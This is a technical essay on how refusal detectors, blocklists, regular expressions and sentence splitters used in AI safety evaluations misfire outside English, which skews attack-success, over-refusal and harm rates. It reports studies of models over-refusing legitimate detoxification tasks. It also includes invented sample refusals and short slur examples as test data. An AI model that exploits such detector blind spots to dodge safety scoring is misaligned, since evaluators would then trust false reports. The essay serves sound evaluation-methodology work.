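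Searching only the start of a response suits English, where "I cannot" comes at the start of the sentence. Japanese, Korean and Turkish normally put the verb last, and the part that means "cannot" is attached to it or follows it. The Japanese sentence この質問には答えられません ("I cannot answer this question") begins with "this question". In these languages, searching only the start for fixed phrases can catch a refusal that opens with an apology, but it will miss most others. Wang and colleagues also use a score that relies on English word order, based on the probability that the model's first token is one like "Sorry" or "I".

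Kashif and colleagues added a rule that any response under 50 characters counts as a refusal. This made no difference in their English data, because every short response they flagged also contained one of the phrases. It could matter a lot in Chinese, because 50 Chinese characters can hold about as much as 150 English ones, enough for a complete answer to a simple question.

### How well lists work in English

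Kashif and colleagues provide the most detailed check. For a study of bias, they asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for example how the model would feel about renting a room to such a person. In the dataset they checked by hand, their rule flagged 67 of 360 responses, and 63 of those were refusals. Its precision (the share of flagged responses that are refusals) was therefore 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 98%.

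Precision doesn't show how many refusals the list missed. Kashif and colleagues searched the remaining responses for other refusal wordings and found none, but did not read a random sample of those responses. If the list missed no refusals, it wrongly flagged 4 of 297 non-refusals, a specificity of 98.7%.

These numbers are good, but all 63 refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which often refused in nearly the same words. A list would probably do worse on a model with more varied refusals.

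All four errors were answers about North Koreans, so counting them as refusals raised the apparent ratio of refusals about North Koreans to refusals about Americans from 2.15 to 2.25. The effect is small, but it shows that a detector can be accurate overall and still bias a comparison between groups.

Wang and colleagues compared string matching with human labels less formally. They report that it caught most refusals of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as how to kill the lights in a room. On harmful prompts they found a minor gap between string matching and the human labels, so they used a trained classifier, WildGuard, for safety in their main experiments. Si and colleagues had people review the string matches because they were reluctant to rely on a judge model alone, which might itself refuse to label a response to a harmful-looking prompt.

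A trained classifier is not necessarily more precise than matching fixed phrases. ProtectAI's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-rejection-v1* describes an English refusal classifier that found 98.1% of the refusals in its test set with a precision of 92.8%, slightly below the 94% of Kashif and colleagues' three phrases. The comparison is rough because the test data were different.

### Answers that look like refusals

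Suppose a user asks for an email to a customer whose parcel is late, and the model writes a good one that includes "I'm sorry for the delay". A detector that searches for "I'm sorry" anywhere in the response counts the email as a refusal. If the prompt was part of an over-refusal test, the model loses credit for doing what the user wanted. A translated list of phrases has the same problem, since a Japanese or Korean email about a late parcel will almost certainly include an apology too.

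Some lists contain entries that are more likely to match answers that aren't refusals. The code of AVISE, another tool for testing the security of AI systems, counts the single word "inappropriate" as a sign of refusal, so it would flag a summary of a company's rules on inappropriate behaviour. AVISE also looks for "I cannot", but it ignores case and does not require the "I" to be a separate word, so the phrase matches inside "AI cannot own a copyright" and "Hawaii cannot".

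Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues use a list that includes "no," at the start of a response, but a model might also begin an ordinary answer to a yes/no question that way. They say their refusal rates may be slightly too low because nobody checked the labels by hand. Entries like this one could also make the rates too high.

Disclaimers are harder to classify. In Kashif and colleagues' hand-checked data, 36 of the 297 non-refusals opened with a statement that the model was an AI and then answered the question. Their own list has no phrase that matches these disclaimers, but a list with "As an AI" could count many of these responses as refusals. They recommend recording responses with disclaimers as a separate category.

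False matches can also hide harmful answers. F5's detector first searches the response for refusal phrases, and passes it to a judge model only if it finds none. If either step detects a refusal, F5 does not check whether the model carried out the attack. A response that says "I cannot recommend this, but here are the steps" could therefore go unchecked. The design works much better for missed refusals, because a Thai refusal that matches none of the phrases still goes to the judge, which may recognise it.

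### A Thai refusal in garak

The scanner garak has a refusal detector called MitigationBypass, with no such second step. According to garak's documentation, it works like this:

1. garak sends the model a request that it should refuse.
2. The detector searches the response for a set of keywords, ignoring case. The keywords come from ChatGPT's refusals in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that the developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, used as training data.
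3. If the detector finds a keyword, the model passes. If it finds none, the response gets a score of 1.0, which means that garak has found a vulnerability.

garak's MitigationBypass detector counts any response without a known refusal phrase as a successful attack. The phrases are in English and the detector doesn't check for harmful content, so a refusal in Thai gets the same score as instructions for making a bomb. If a model refuses 100 harmful requests in Thai, the detector reports 100 vulnerabilities, unless the user has turned on garak's translation option.

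garak's documentation lists the MitigationBypass detector as English-only. Every garak detector has a field for the languages it supports, and this one's is set to "en". Someone who sees only the final percentage could easily miss this.

garak also has a newer detector, ModernBERTRefusal, which uses a small language model instead of a phrase list. Its developers trained it on about 19,900 synthetic responses to tell refusals from other text. It doesn't need an exact phrase, so it should cope better with new wording. But garak declares it English-only as well, and again reports a vulnerability when it doesn't recognise a refusal.

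A third detector, Prefixes, scores the opposite way and reports a problem when a response starts with a common refusal phrase. The same Thai refusal therefore fails MitigationBypass and passes Prefixes, because neither detector recognises it.

Spaces in a keyword can also matter. The security company AccuKnox lists the keywords of a garak detector that checks whether a model disputes a false claim. One is " not ", with a space on each side, which prevents a match inside "nothing" or "another". But the Thai word for "not", ไม่, usually has no spaces around it, and in Turkish "not" is often a syllable inside the verb.

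AVISE's phrase detector also uses only English patterns, and the examples in Future AGI's documentation for its detector are all in English. Future AGI also counts an empty response as a refusal, so a model that returned nothing to prompts in Amharic would get a refusal rate of 100%.

Some refusal detectors aim to cover languages other than English. *Refusal Classifier*, by the developer natong19, describes a detector built on a multilingual model and lists coverage of over 1,800 languages. The detector would still need testing in each language, because it may fail to recognise refusals in a language that its base model can process.

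### Five languages, two lists

The obvious remedy is to translate the list. The table shows what happens to two refusals in each of five languages. The English list consists of "I'm sorry" and "I can't help", and the last column uses translations of those two phrases:

- Japanese: 申し訳ありません, お手伝いできません
- Thai: ขออภัย, ฉันไม่สามารถช่วย
- Turkish: üzgünüm, yardımcı olamam
- Korean: 죄송합니다, 도와드릴 수 없습니다

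The search ignores case and covers the whole response.

| Language | Refusal | Meaning | English list | Own-language list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | | found | found |
| English | I won't be able to help with that. | | missed | missed |
| Japanese | 申し訳ありませんが、お手伝いできません。 | I'm sorry, but I can't help. | missed | found |
| Japanese | 申し訳ございませんが、お答えいたしかねます。 | I'm very sorry, but I'm unable to answer. | missed | missed |
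| Thai | ขออภัย ฉันไม่สามารถช่วยเรื่องนี้ได้ | Sorry, I can't help with this. | missed | found |
| Thai | ขอโทษครับ ผมช่วยเรื่องนี้ไม่ได้ | Sorry, I can't help with this. | missed | missed |
| Turkish | Üzgünüm, bu konuda yardımcı olamam. | I'm sorry, I can't help with this. | missed | found |
| Turkish | Maalesef bu konuda yardımcı olamıyorum. | Unfortunately, I can't help with this. | missed | missed |
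| Korean | 죄송합니다. 도와드릴 수 없습니다. | I'm sorry. I can't help. | missed | found |
| Korean | 죄송하지만 도와드리기 어렵습니다. | I'm sorry, but it's difficult to help. | missed | missed |

These are invented sentences, so they show how a list can fail but not how often it fails on real responses.

The second Japanese refusal uses a more formal apology, 申し訳ございません. The main verb ends in かねます, which means "be unable to" but is not grammatically negative, so even a search for ません, the usual polite negative ending, would find only the apology. The second Thai refusal uses another word for "sorry" and the pronoun ผม, which men use for "I", and puts "cannot" at the end of the sentence. The second Korean refusal joins "but" to the apology, which changes the apology's ending, and then calls helping "difficult", a polite way to decline. Such indirect refusals may be common, since annotators in the ten-language test by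 government institutes noticed that Korean and Japanese responses tended to avoid a direct no.

A longer list would catch all of these, just as adding "I won't" would catch the second English sentence. But translating a longer English list would be inefficient. Much of it consists of contractions, which usually have the same translation as their full forms, and it doesn't account for Thai pronouns or levels of politeness in Japanese. Someone who knows the language would have to write the list, preferably after reading many real refusals.

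### When "cannot" is an ending

In English, "I cannot" works with any verb. In Turkish, it is a series of endings, and they change with the tense. "I can't help" can be:

- yardımcı olamam
- yardımcı olamıyorum
- yardımcı olamayacağım

The last two literally mean "I am not being able to help" and "I will not be able to help", but a chatbot could use any of the three to refuse. None of them contains another, so a list with only one form misses the other two.

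A list would also need the forms for "we", and separate entries for every verb a model might use to refuse, such as answer, provide, give, write or explain. With ten verbs, three tenses, and both "I" and "we", the list would need 60 entries to cover what "I cannot" and "we cannot" cover in English.

An alternative is to search for a shorter phrase, such as "yardımcı olam", which all three forms above contain. But this doesn't work for every verb. "I can't give" is veremem, veremiyorum or veremeyeceğim, and the part they share, verem, is also the Turkish word for tuberculosis, so a search for it would count an answer about tuberculosis as a refusal. Searching only for the ending -amam, as in olamam, is worse because it also matches tamam ("OK"), so a model that began its answer to a harmful request with "OK" would appear to have refused.

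The Korean phrase 수 없습니다 ("cannot") works with almost any verb. Korean often leaves out the subject, so it can mean "I cannot", "you cannot" or "it cannot". A factual answer explaining that people cannot live without water might contain it. Japanese できません has the same problem. The "I" in "I cannot" helps an English detector tell a refusal from a general statement, but Korean and Japanese sentences often have no equivalent word to search for.

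### When the same letters don't match

Kashif and colleagues found out by accident how much a single character can matter. In their second dataset, Llama 3.1 answered 20 prompts about North Koreans with "I can't assist with that request", using a curly apostrophe. Their original pattern had a straight one, so it missed all 20:

| | Straight apostrophe only | Both apostrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals found | 71 | 91 |
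| Refusals on North Korean prompts | 38 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Refusals on American prompts | 33 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| North Korean to American ratio | 1.15 | 1.76 |

A mismatched apostrophe hid over a fifth of the refusals and most of the difference between the two groups, even though the text was in English and the researchers had chosen the phrases for the purpose. AVISE's code also has only the straight apostrophe in "can't", so it would miss the same 20 responses unless it converts the text somewhere else. garak's general string detector has a normalization setting, but it is off by default.

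The Turkish letter I, like İ, causes mismatches when a program ignores case. Its lower-case form is ı, but Python turns it into i, which is the lower-case form of İ. For example, Python changes the first word of the refusal "Irkçı içerik üretemem" ("I can't produce racist content") to irkçı, which doesn't match the correct lower-case spelling in the list, ırkçı. Unicode normalization can't fix this, because i and ı are different letters.

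A program could apply Turkish rules instead and turn every I into ı. But if the model replied in English, "I cannot" would become "ı cannot", which would not match the English list. To handle both languages, the program has to identify the language of each response before changing its case.

In Japanese refusals, NFKC converts full-width letters to standard ones, but no form of Unicode normalization makes お手伝いできません match お手伝い出来ません. Both mean "I can't help", and the second writes "can" with Chinese characters, so a list of refusal phrases needs both spellings.

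### What a missed refusal does to the scores

A missed refusal makes the model look unsafe if the prompt was harmful and helpful if it was harmless. Suppose a model behaves identically in English and Thai, refusing 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones. The English phrase list matches 90% of the refusals and the Thai list matches half, with no false matches in either language. The harness counts every harmful request without a detected refusal as a successful attack.

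| | True value | English list | Thai list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 10% | 19% | 55% |
| Over-refusal | 10% | 9% | 5% |

The evaluator would conclude that the model is much easier to attack in Thai and also less prone to refusing harmless requests. Its safety training would seem to have carried over only partly to Thai, which could well be true of another model. Olmo-3.1-32B showed the same pattern in the study by Neuwinger and colleagues, with a judge model as the detector. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the pattern alone whether the model or the phrase list is responsible. To find out, someone has to read a sample of the Thai responses that the list did not flag.

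The effect on attack success is large here because most responses to harmful prompts are refusals, so the phrase list can miss many of them. A model that rarely refuses would be affected much less. Poor detection therefore distorts the scores of the safest models most and can change their ranking.

A separate detector for harmful content helps, but it can also misjudge refusals. *Refusal Scorer*, part of Microsoft's documentation for its testing tool PyRIT, explains that some of PyRIT's harm detectors give high scores to responses like "Sorry I can't help you build a bomb" because they mention building a bomb. It suggests combining these detectors with a refusal detector. If the refusal detector misses a refusal in Thai, the result depends on the harm detector alone.

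Kashif and colleagues found a more extreme case when they ran bias detectors on 154 refusals. One detector used HurtLex, a word list for finding hateful language. It flagged every refusal because it split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex contains "can". With that entry removed, the detector flagged 21% of the refusals in one dataset and 25% in the other.

### Low refusal rates in Chinese

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, January 2026) reported very low over-refusal in Chinese. The researchers asked models to rewrite hate speech so that it was no longer toxic, a legitimate task that models sometimes refuse because the source text is hateful. GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese texts. At the other extreme, Gemma 2 9B refused over 40% of the Spanish ones.

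Im and colleagues got their figure of 0.44% by having a judge model, Microsoft's Phi-4, label each response. They didn't use an English phrase list, which could easily produce a figure like this by missing every refusal written in Chinese. They also counted responses that did the task but added moral advice, which should have raised the rate.

The judge, Phi-4, could still have been worse at recognising refusals in Chinese. Im and colleagues found that it agreed with the consensus of human annotators on 87% of 200 responses, but they don't break this figure down by language, so it is weak evidence about Chinese. However, Phi-4 would have to be extremely bad at recognising Chinese refusals to explain the result. GPT-4o mini refused 11.78% of the texts in HateXplain, one of the English datasets. If the true Chinese rate were the same, Phi-4 would have missed about 96% of the refusals.

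A more serious problem is that the Chinese and English texts came from separate collections, which, as Im and colleagues acknowledge, makes it impossible to isolate the effect of language. HateXplain is also a demanding comparison, since models refused it more often than the other English datasets, possibly because it mentions more social groups.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating it. They translated the HateXplain texts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translated the results back into English. The refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. Both versions started from the same texts, so differences between datasets can't explain the drop. Translation might explain it, if the Chinese versions of the hate speech were milder or less clear. Translating the results back into English could also have changed the wording of refusals.

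The low Chinese refusal rate is probably mostly real for this model and task. Im and colleagues interpret it as a sign that models are less sensitive to toxic content in Chinese, not that they are better at the task. They can't confirm this from their data, because they tested only requests that the models should have accepted. Researchers would need harmful Chinese requests and a refusal detector with known accuracy in Chinese to find out whether the same models also fail to refuse when they should.

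## Word lists and patterns for harmful content and personal data

A blocklist is a list of words and phrases that a program treats as signs of harmful content. Harnesses and moderation filters use blocklists to flag insults, slurs and sexual material, and developers use them to keep web pages out of training data. Programs search for patterns instead of blocklisted words to find personal data such as phone numbers, which have a recognisable form but no fixed wording.

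A program can look for a listed word anywhere in the text, or only where it stands between word boundaries. *Regular expression HOWTO*, the official guide to search patterns in the Python programming language, shows why the choice matters in English. A search for "class" anywhere also finds "declassified" and "subclass", and a program that replaces "word" with "deed" everywhere turns "swordfish" into "sdeedfish". Requiring boundaries prevents these errors and has little drawback in English, because most words have only a few forms and a list can include them all.

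### Eight texts, two ways to search

The table's third column shows whether the text contains the listed word in its listed meaning. The last two columns show what a Python program finds.

| Listed word | Text | Listed meaning? | Anywhere | Between boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese 做爱 (have sex) | 做爱心早餐 (make a breakfast with love) | no | found | not found |
| Chinese 做爱 | 他们在做爱 (they are having sex) | yes | found | not found |
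| Korean 시발 (a swear word) | 시발점 (starting point) | no | found | not found |
| Korean 바보 (fool) | 바보야 (you fool) | yes | found | not found |
| Turkish mal (slang for idiot) | normal (normal) | no | found | not found |
| Turkish salak (idiot) | salaksın (you're an idiot) | yes | found | not found |
| Thai ขี้ (shit) | ขี้เกียจ (lazy) | no | found | found |
| Thai ขี้ | ขี้ (shit) | yes | found | not found |

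Searching for the listed word anywhere in a text finds it in all eight texts, including the four harmless ones. In the Chinese text about breakfast, 做 means "make" and 爱心 means "love", so the match runs from one word into the next. Searching only between word boundaries avoids three of the four false matches but also misses all four real ones.

A compromise for Turkish and Korean is to require a boundary only at the start of the word, since most endings come after the stem. This finds salaksın and 바보야 and does not flag "normal". But it flags 시발점 again, along with Turkish maliyet (cost), and it misses salağı, the object form of salak, because the final k changes to ğ.

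Short entries are the most likely to cause false matches when a search ignores word boundaries. 操 is a swear word on its own, but it also appears in 操场 (playground) and 体操 (gymnastics). Tools that help people compile lists can produce such entries by accident. In a 2016 discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator about a Chinese list for Wikipedia, a contributor noticed that the word statistics seemed to split Chinese words into single characters.

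Longer texts are also more likely to contain a false match. If 1% of harmless 100-character passages contain one, about 18% of harmless 2,000-character responses will (1 − 0.99²⁰). A list that works well on short comments can therefore do badly on a chatbot's long answers.

### What Python treats as a word boundary

The Thai results in the table seem reversed because of how Python defines a word boundary. Programmers usually write searches like these as regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. In this notation, `\w` stands for a word character, `\d` for a digit and `\b` for a word boundary. A boundary occurs wherever a word character meets a non-word character, or where the text starts or ends with a word character.

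In Python, `\w` matches numbers, the underscore and every character that the Unicode database marks as a letter. Chinese characters count as letters, so Python treats 做爱心早餐 as one word with boundaries only at its two ends.

Unicode classifies Thai consonants as letters, but it classifies tone signs and the vowels written above or below a consonant as marks, which Python does not treat as word characters. ขี้ is a consonant followed by two marks. When it stands alone, there is no word character on either side of its right-hand end, so Python finds no boundary there and the search fails. In ขี้เกียจ, a letter follows the marks, so Python finds a boundary in the middle of the word and reports a match.

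A program that collects the runs of word characters in ฉันตอบคำถามนี้ไม่ได้ ("I cannot answer this question") gets ฉ, นตอบคำถามน, ไม and ได, none of which is a word in the sentence.

nlmiles (2007) complained to Python's developers that `\w` split Hindi words into small pieces. One developer replied that marks usually separate words, but another pointed out that Hindi vowel signs are part of the word. In a 2013 test in the same discussion, Python's built-in `re` module matched only the first of the six code points in हिन्दी ("Hindi"), while the separate `regex` module matched all six. Unicode recommends counting marks as word characters, but `re` still does not count them.

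The same definition affects blocklists in other Indian languages. RegEx4All (2009) found that `\b` could not separate the Gujarati word રત from રતા, which has one more vowel sign. In a later report on Python's bug tracker, a search for words that begin with the vowel "ai" returned five results in a Tamil text that contained only two such words.

### The same pattern in another programming language

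A pattern can also change its meaning when someone copies it into a different program. A comparison by Regular-Expressions.info lists `\b` as Unicode-aware in Python 3, Perl and Ruby, but as limited to ASCII in Java, JavaScript and R. An ASCII-only engine does not treat Chinese characters as word characters, so it finds no boundaries around 做爱, and a search for the word between boundaries fails even when it stands alone. In Turkish, the same kind of search for su (water) matches inside suç (crime), because the engine treats ç as a break.

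*Censored pattern*, a thread on the support forum of the discussion software Discourse, describes the effect as turning every character outside basic English letters and digits into white space. The writer suggests leaving out `\b`. In February 2026, Discourse's developers merged a fix that treats characters from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and several other scripts as boundaries. Listed words in these scripts now match inside running text, but the search effectively ignores word boundaries, so 做爱 would match in the breakfast sentence. The fix treats Korean the same way even though Korean has spaces, which brings back the false match in 시발점.

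Unicode also defines a more complex kind of word boundary. Its rules have no connection to `\w`, according to Regular-Expressions.info. They keep Hindi vowel signs attached to their words, but a program still needs a dictionary or a trained word segmenter to find words in Thai or Chinese.

### Phone numbers written next to letters

Chinese mobile numbers have 11 digits, so a simple detector might search for `\b\d{11}\b`, meaning 11 digits with a word boundary on each side. It finds the number in "电话：13800000000" ("phone: 13800000000"), but not in "电话13800000000", because 话 and 1 both count as word characters and there is no boundary between them.

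In Korean, the same pattern can fail at the end of the number. In "01000000000로 연락하세요" ("contact me at 01000000000"), it fails because the ending 로 directly follows the last digit. In Thai, where mobile numbers have ten digits, the result depends on the last character of the word before the number. A ten-digit version of the pattern misses โทร0800000000 ("call 0800000000") because โทร ends in a letter, but finds เบอร์0800000000 ("number 0800000000") because เบอร์ ends in a mark.

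Python can restrict `\b` to ASCII, which fixes all of these examples. But the same setting restricts `\d`, so the detector would then miss numbers written in the full-width digits that sometimes appear in Japanese text. A better pattern is `(?<!\d)\d{11}(?!\d)`, which doesn't rely on word boundaries and matches 11 digits as long as no other digit comes directly before or after them. But it will also match some order numbers and product codes that the original pattern would have ignored.

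Dedicated detectors of personal data do more than match digits. Microsoft's open-source Presidio, for example, combines patterns with checksums, nearby context words and trained models that recognise names. The checksums work in any language, but the context words and models need support for the language of the text.

If an evaluation uses a pattern to count how often a model reveals phone numbers, any numbers the pattern misses make the model look better at protecting privacy than it is. If a developer uses the same pattern to remove personal data from responses, the missed numbers reach the user.

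### The C4 filter and half of the Chinese web pages

C4 is a collection of cleaned web pages that Google built to train language models. Its filter drops any page that contains a word from a public blocklist. This reduces the English collection from 380 GB to 305 GB, or by about a fifth.

That list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, covers fewer than 30 languages, including Thai, Turkish, Korean, Japanese, Chinese and Klingon. Its maintainers no longer update it. A successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, combines lists from around the web and contains more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its maintainers ask native speakers to review the words.

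The clearest evidence of damage comes from mC4, the multilingual version of the collection. *UniMax* (2023), which describes the training of the multilingual umT5 models, deleted from the filter any term that removed more than 10% of a language's documents. These terms were in Chinese or Japanese and were substrings of common, harmless words. Deleting them more than doubled the amount of Chinese text that passed the filter.

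These false matches suggest that the filter didn't require boundaries in Chinese and Japanese text, since a boundary rule would have blocked most of them. *UniMax* doesn't mention Thai, for which a filter's designers also have to choose whether to require boundaries.

This evidence comes from a training-data filter, not a safety evaluation, but a harness that applied the same list in the same way would flag the same harmless words. The 10% rule is useful because people can apply it without reading the language. It has to be run on ordinary text, though, because a correctly listed word could appear in over 10% of the responses to an attack. It also catches only the worst entries, so a term that wrongly removed 9% of all documents would stay on the list.

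*UniMax* also let a random 0.1% of the documents with listed words through the filter, so that models would be exposed to every term at least occasionally. This exposure is likely to help them detect toxic text later.

### Toxicity lists for 200 languages

Meta's translation project No Language Left Behind (NLLB) compiled the lists with the widest coverage, which contain profanities, insults, hate speech terms and explicit language in 200 languages. The ETOX detector searches for the words on these lists. According to *Nollywood* (2024), human translators created the lists, and ETOX counts a word as present if it appears as a token surrounded by spaces or punctuation.

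Applied literally to Thai or Chinese, this rule would miss almost everything, so the detector needs some way to split the text first. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) states that segmentation accuracy can affect the quality of its detectors, as can the length of the list and the amount of toxic text that contains no toxic words. It also acknowledges that converting text to lower case makes some different words identical.

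For languages with spaces, the main question is whether the lists contain enough word forms. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) reports a manual check in several languages. Reviewers read every sentence the detector had flagged to find listed words used in a harmless sense, and a sample of unflagged sentences to find missing plurals, verb forms and similar gaps.

*ReSeTOX* (2023) summarises the outcome as no lack of word forms and a low rate of false positives for most of the languages evaluated. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for all 200 languages, because an unchecked language could have far more endings than those that were checked. Toxic sentences are also rare in ordinary text, so a sample of unflagged sentences may contain too few of them to reveal many gaps.

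Meta built the lists to detect added toxicity, meaning toxic words in a translation that have no counterpart in the original. A missed word can raise or lower the score. If a Turkish original contains salaksın and the list has only salak, the detector finds nothing in the original but finds "idiot" in a correct English translation, so the translator appears to have added an insult. If a translator inserts salaksın into a Turkish text, the detector misses the added insult.

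### How the errors move a harm rate

In an ordinary harm rate, false matches push the figure up and missed words push it down. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses in each language, and 50 of them are harmful each time, so the true harm rate is always 5%. The error counts in this table are invented:

| Language and search | Harmful responses found | Harmless responses flagged | Measured harm rate |
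|---|---|---|---|
| English, between boundaries | 40 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 5.0% |
| Chinese, anywhere | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 14.0% |
| Chinese, between boundaries | 2 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 0.2% |
| Turkish, between boundaries | 15 of 50 | 5 of 950 | 2.0% |

One setting determines whether the model looks almost three times as harmful in Chinese as in English or almost perfectly safe. The English figure is exactly right only because the ten missed responses and the ten false matches cancel out.

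The size of the distortion also depends on how common harmful responses are. If half of all responses were harmful, as might happen under a successful attack, the same error rates would give the correct 50% for the Chinese search without boundaries and about 15% for Turkish. False matches matter most in tests with ordinary prompts, where nearly all responses are harmless, and missed words in attack tests.

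### Judging words or judging behaviour

Better matching may not be enough to identify harmful messages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that moderation tools judge the words of a message when the harm lies in what the message does. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could be a step in grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but is harmless if an older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present. A word list can't distinguish these cases because the wording is identical.

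They also argue that behaviours such as demanding secrecy or payment occur in every language, though the words for them differ. A tool that recognised the behaviours would therefore need to detect similar things in every language.

To test how existing tools cope, Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on hate-speech test cases in 11 languages, written or checked by native speakers. One set consisted of harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes a hateful statement in order to reject it. The other consisted of hateful sentences with no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. These are the results for a blocklist based on HurtLex and for Qwen3Guard 8B, a language model trained to detect unsafe content:

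| Language | Blocklist: harmless flagged | Blocklist: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Mandarin | 41.5% | 54.3% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% | 31.1% | 18.6% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The blocklist does no better than chance at telling hateful text from harmless text. Where it catches more hate, it also flags more harmless text. It catches much of the hate through words for groups of people, such as 黑人 (Black people), and the same words cause its false positives. It flags nothing in Hindi because the list is in the Devanagari script and the test sentences are in Latin letters. An evaluator who looked only at false positives would see none in Hindi and wrongly conclude that the blocklist works best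 for Hindi speakers.

Sabadin and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to how much of each language the list covers. The matching rule may also contribute, and the results don't separate the two causes. The researchers searched for dictionary forms as whole words, except in Mandarin, where they searched for substrings. Polish words change their endings and Arabic attaches "the" and "and" to the following word, so a whole-word search would miss listed words in those languages that it would find in English. The substring search could have raised the Mandarin figures.

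The test is also hard for blocklists by design, because none of its hateful sentences contain the kind of word a blocklist looks for. The figures show what blocklists miss, but they don't measure how well blocklists catch open insults. The guard model was at a disadvantage too, because its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot rather than to detect hate speech.

The other half of the argument, that judging behaviour would work better and more evenly across languages, is untested. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that test sets for grooming, coercion and scams do not exist yet. All three authors disclose that they work for or advise a company that develops behavioural detection. The argument is also weaker for personal data, because a detector can recognise a phone number mostly by its form.

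The case for word lists is mainly practical. They need almost no computing power, and *Nollywood* points out that they are transparent and that trained classifiers can't easily be extended to hundreds of languages. In 2023, *ReSeTOX* compared ETOX, which covered 200 languages, with Detoxify, a popular classifier that covered seven. The difference has since narrowed, as Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages. But the Arabic and Hindi results show that a classifier can cover a language and still protect it poorly, and for languages without coverage, a word list may be the only tool available.

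Lists are also easier to repair. *UniMax* could find the terms that were blocking Chinese pages and delete them. Someone could also add Latin-letter spellings to the Hindi list without training a model, which would catch open slurs in Hindi but not the implicit hate in this test.

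## What counts as a sentence

A toxicity filter that checks a response one sentence at a time has to find where each sentence ends. In English, a program can look for full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and then rule out abbreviations such as "Dr." In Japanese the full stop is a different character, and in Thai there normally isn't one. A program that finds no endings treats the whole response as one sentence and doesn't report an error.

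Even in English, people disagree about what a sentence is. *Where's the Point?* (Minixhofer, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2023) gives examples from three collections of hand-split text that treat quotations, brackets and semicolons differently. Programs need a working definition. Older tools define a sentence as text that ends in one of a few punctuation marks, while newer ones put a boundary wherever a trained model predicts one.

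### How Punkt finds the end of a sentence

Many Python programs split text with NLTK, a language-processing library. Its sentence splitter, Punkt, follows an algorithm that Kiss and Strunk published in *Unsupervised Multilingual Sentence Boundary Detection* (2006). They focused on abbreviations, which often make up as many as 30% of the possible sentence endings in a text.

Punkt learns abbreviations from a large body of unlabelled text. For each word that appears before a full stop, it compares the hypothesis that a full stop follows this word as often as it follows words in general with the hypothesis that one follows it 99% of the time. Words that fit the second hypothesis, are short and contain other full stops (as in "U.S.") get high scores, and Punkt adds the highest-scoring ones to its list of abbreviations. A second pass uses the neighbouring words to identify abbreviations that also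 end a sentence, and to catch initials and ordinal numbers.

Punkt's average accuracy was 98.74% on newspaper text in 11 languages, including Turkish, all written in the Latin alphabet. Punkt can learn new abbreviations in another language, but not new punctuation. In NLTK's code, only ".", "?" and "!" can end a sentence, and a space or certain punctuation marks must come next. The table shows what the English version does with five texts that mean "I cannot answer this question. Please ask another question." and with one Thai sentence that contains a date.

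| Language | Text | Sentences | Pieces from Punkt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Bu soruyu cevaplayamam. Başka bir soru sorun. | 2 | 2 |
| Korean | 이 질문에 답할 수 없습니다. 다른 질문을 해 주세요. | 2 | 2 |
| Japanese | この質問には答えられません。別の質問をしてください。 | 2 | 1 |
| Chinese | 我不能回答这个问题。请问别的问题。 | 2 | 1 |
| Thai | ฉันตอบคำถามนี้ไม่ได้ กรุณาถามคำถามอื่น | 2 | 1 |
| Thai | เขาเกิดใน พ.ศ. 2500 (He was born in 2500 B.E.) | 1 | 2 |

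In the last row, พ.ศ. abbreviates "Buddhist Era". The English model doesn't include this abbreviation, so Punkt ends a sentence in the middle of the date. The few breaks that Punkt finds in Thai text are therefore likely to be wrong.

To make Punkt split Japanese sentences, a developer would have to add 。 to its list of marks and change its rule about what comes next, because Japanese writers don't put a space after 。 and Punkt would otherwise still reject it. Line breaks don't help, because Punkt doesn't count them as sentence endings.

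NLTK's sentence-splitting function uses the English model unless the developer asks for another. A Stack Overflow answer to a question by Michael lists 18 available languages, including Turkish and Finnish but not Japanese, Thai, Chinese or Korean. A developer who forgets to set the language will still get reasonable results in Turkish most of the time. But Turkish marks ordinal numbers with a full stop, so the English model could split "2. Dünya Savaşı" (the Second World War) after the number.

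Other splitters have similar gaps. For the news collection Multilingual Open Text, Palen-Michel and colleagues tried a multilingual model called Ersatz, which can end a sentence only at a punctuation mark. It split Swahili text after "Dkt." (Dr.) and Greek text after initials. It was unusable for Amharic and Tigrinya because it didn't recognise the punctuation of their script. The team found other tools for many languages, including PyThaiNLP for Thai, and released sentence breaks only where they thought the results were reliable enough. Five of the 44 languages have none: Bambara, Bangla, Georgian, Kurdish and Tibetan. Even the released breaks had not been independently checked, partly because good test sets are rare.

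### Splitters that predict boundaries

Minixhofer and colleagues avoided punctuation rules by defining a sentence as any sequence of characters that a line break could plausibly follow. They removed the line breaks from web text in 85 languages and trained a model to predict where they had been. The model gives every character a probability of being followed by a line break, and a sentence ends wherever that probability passes a threshold. The method needs no text split into sentences by hand, and it works in Thai as well as English.

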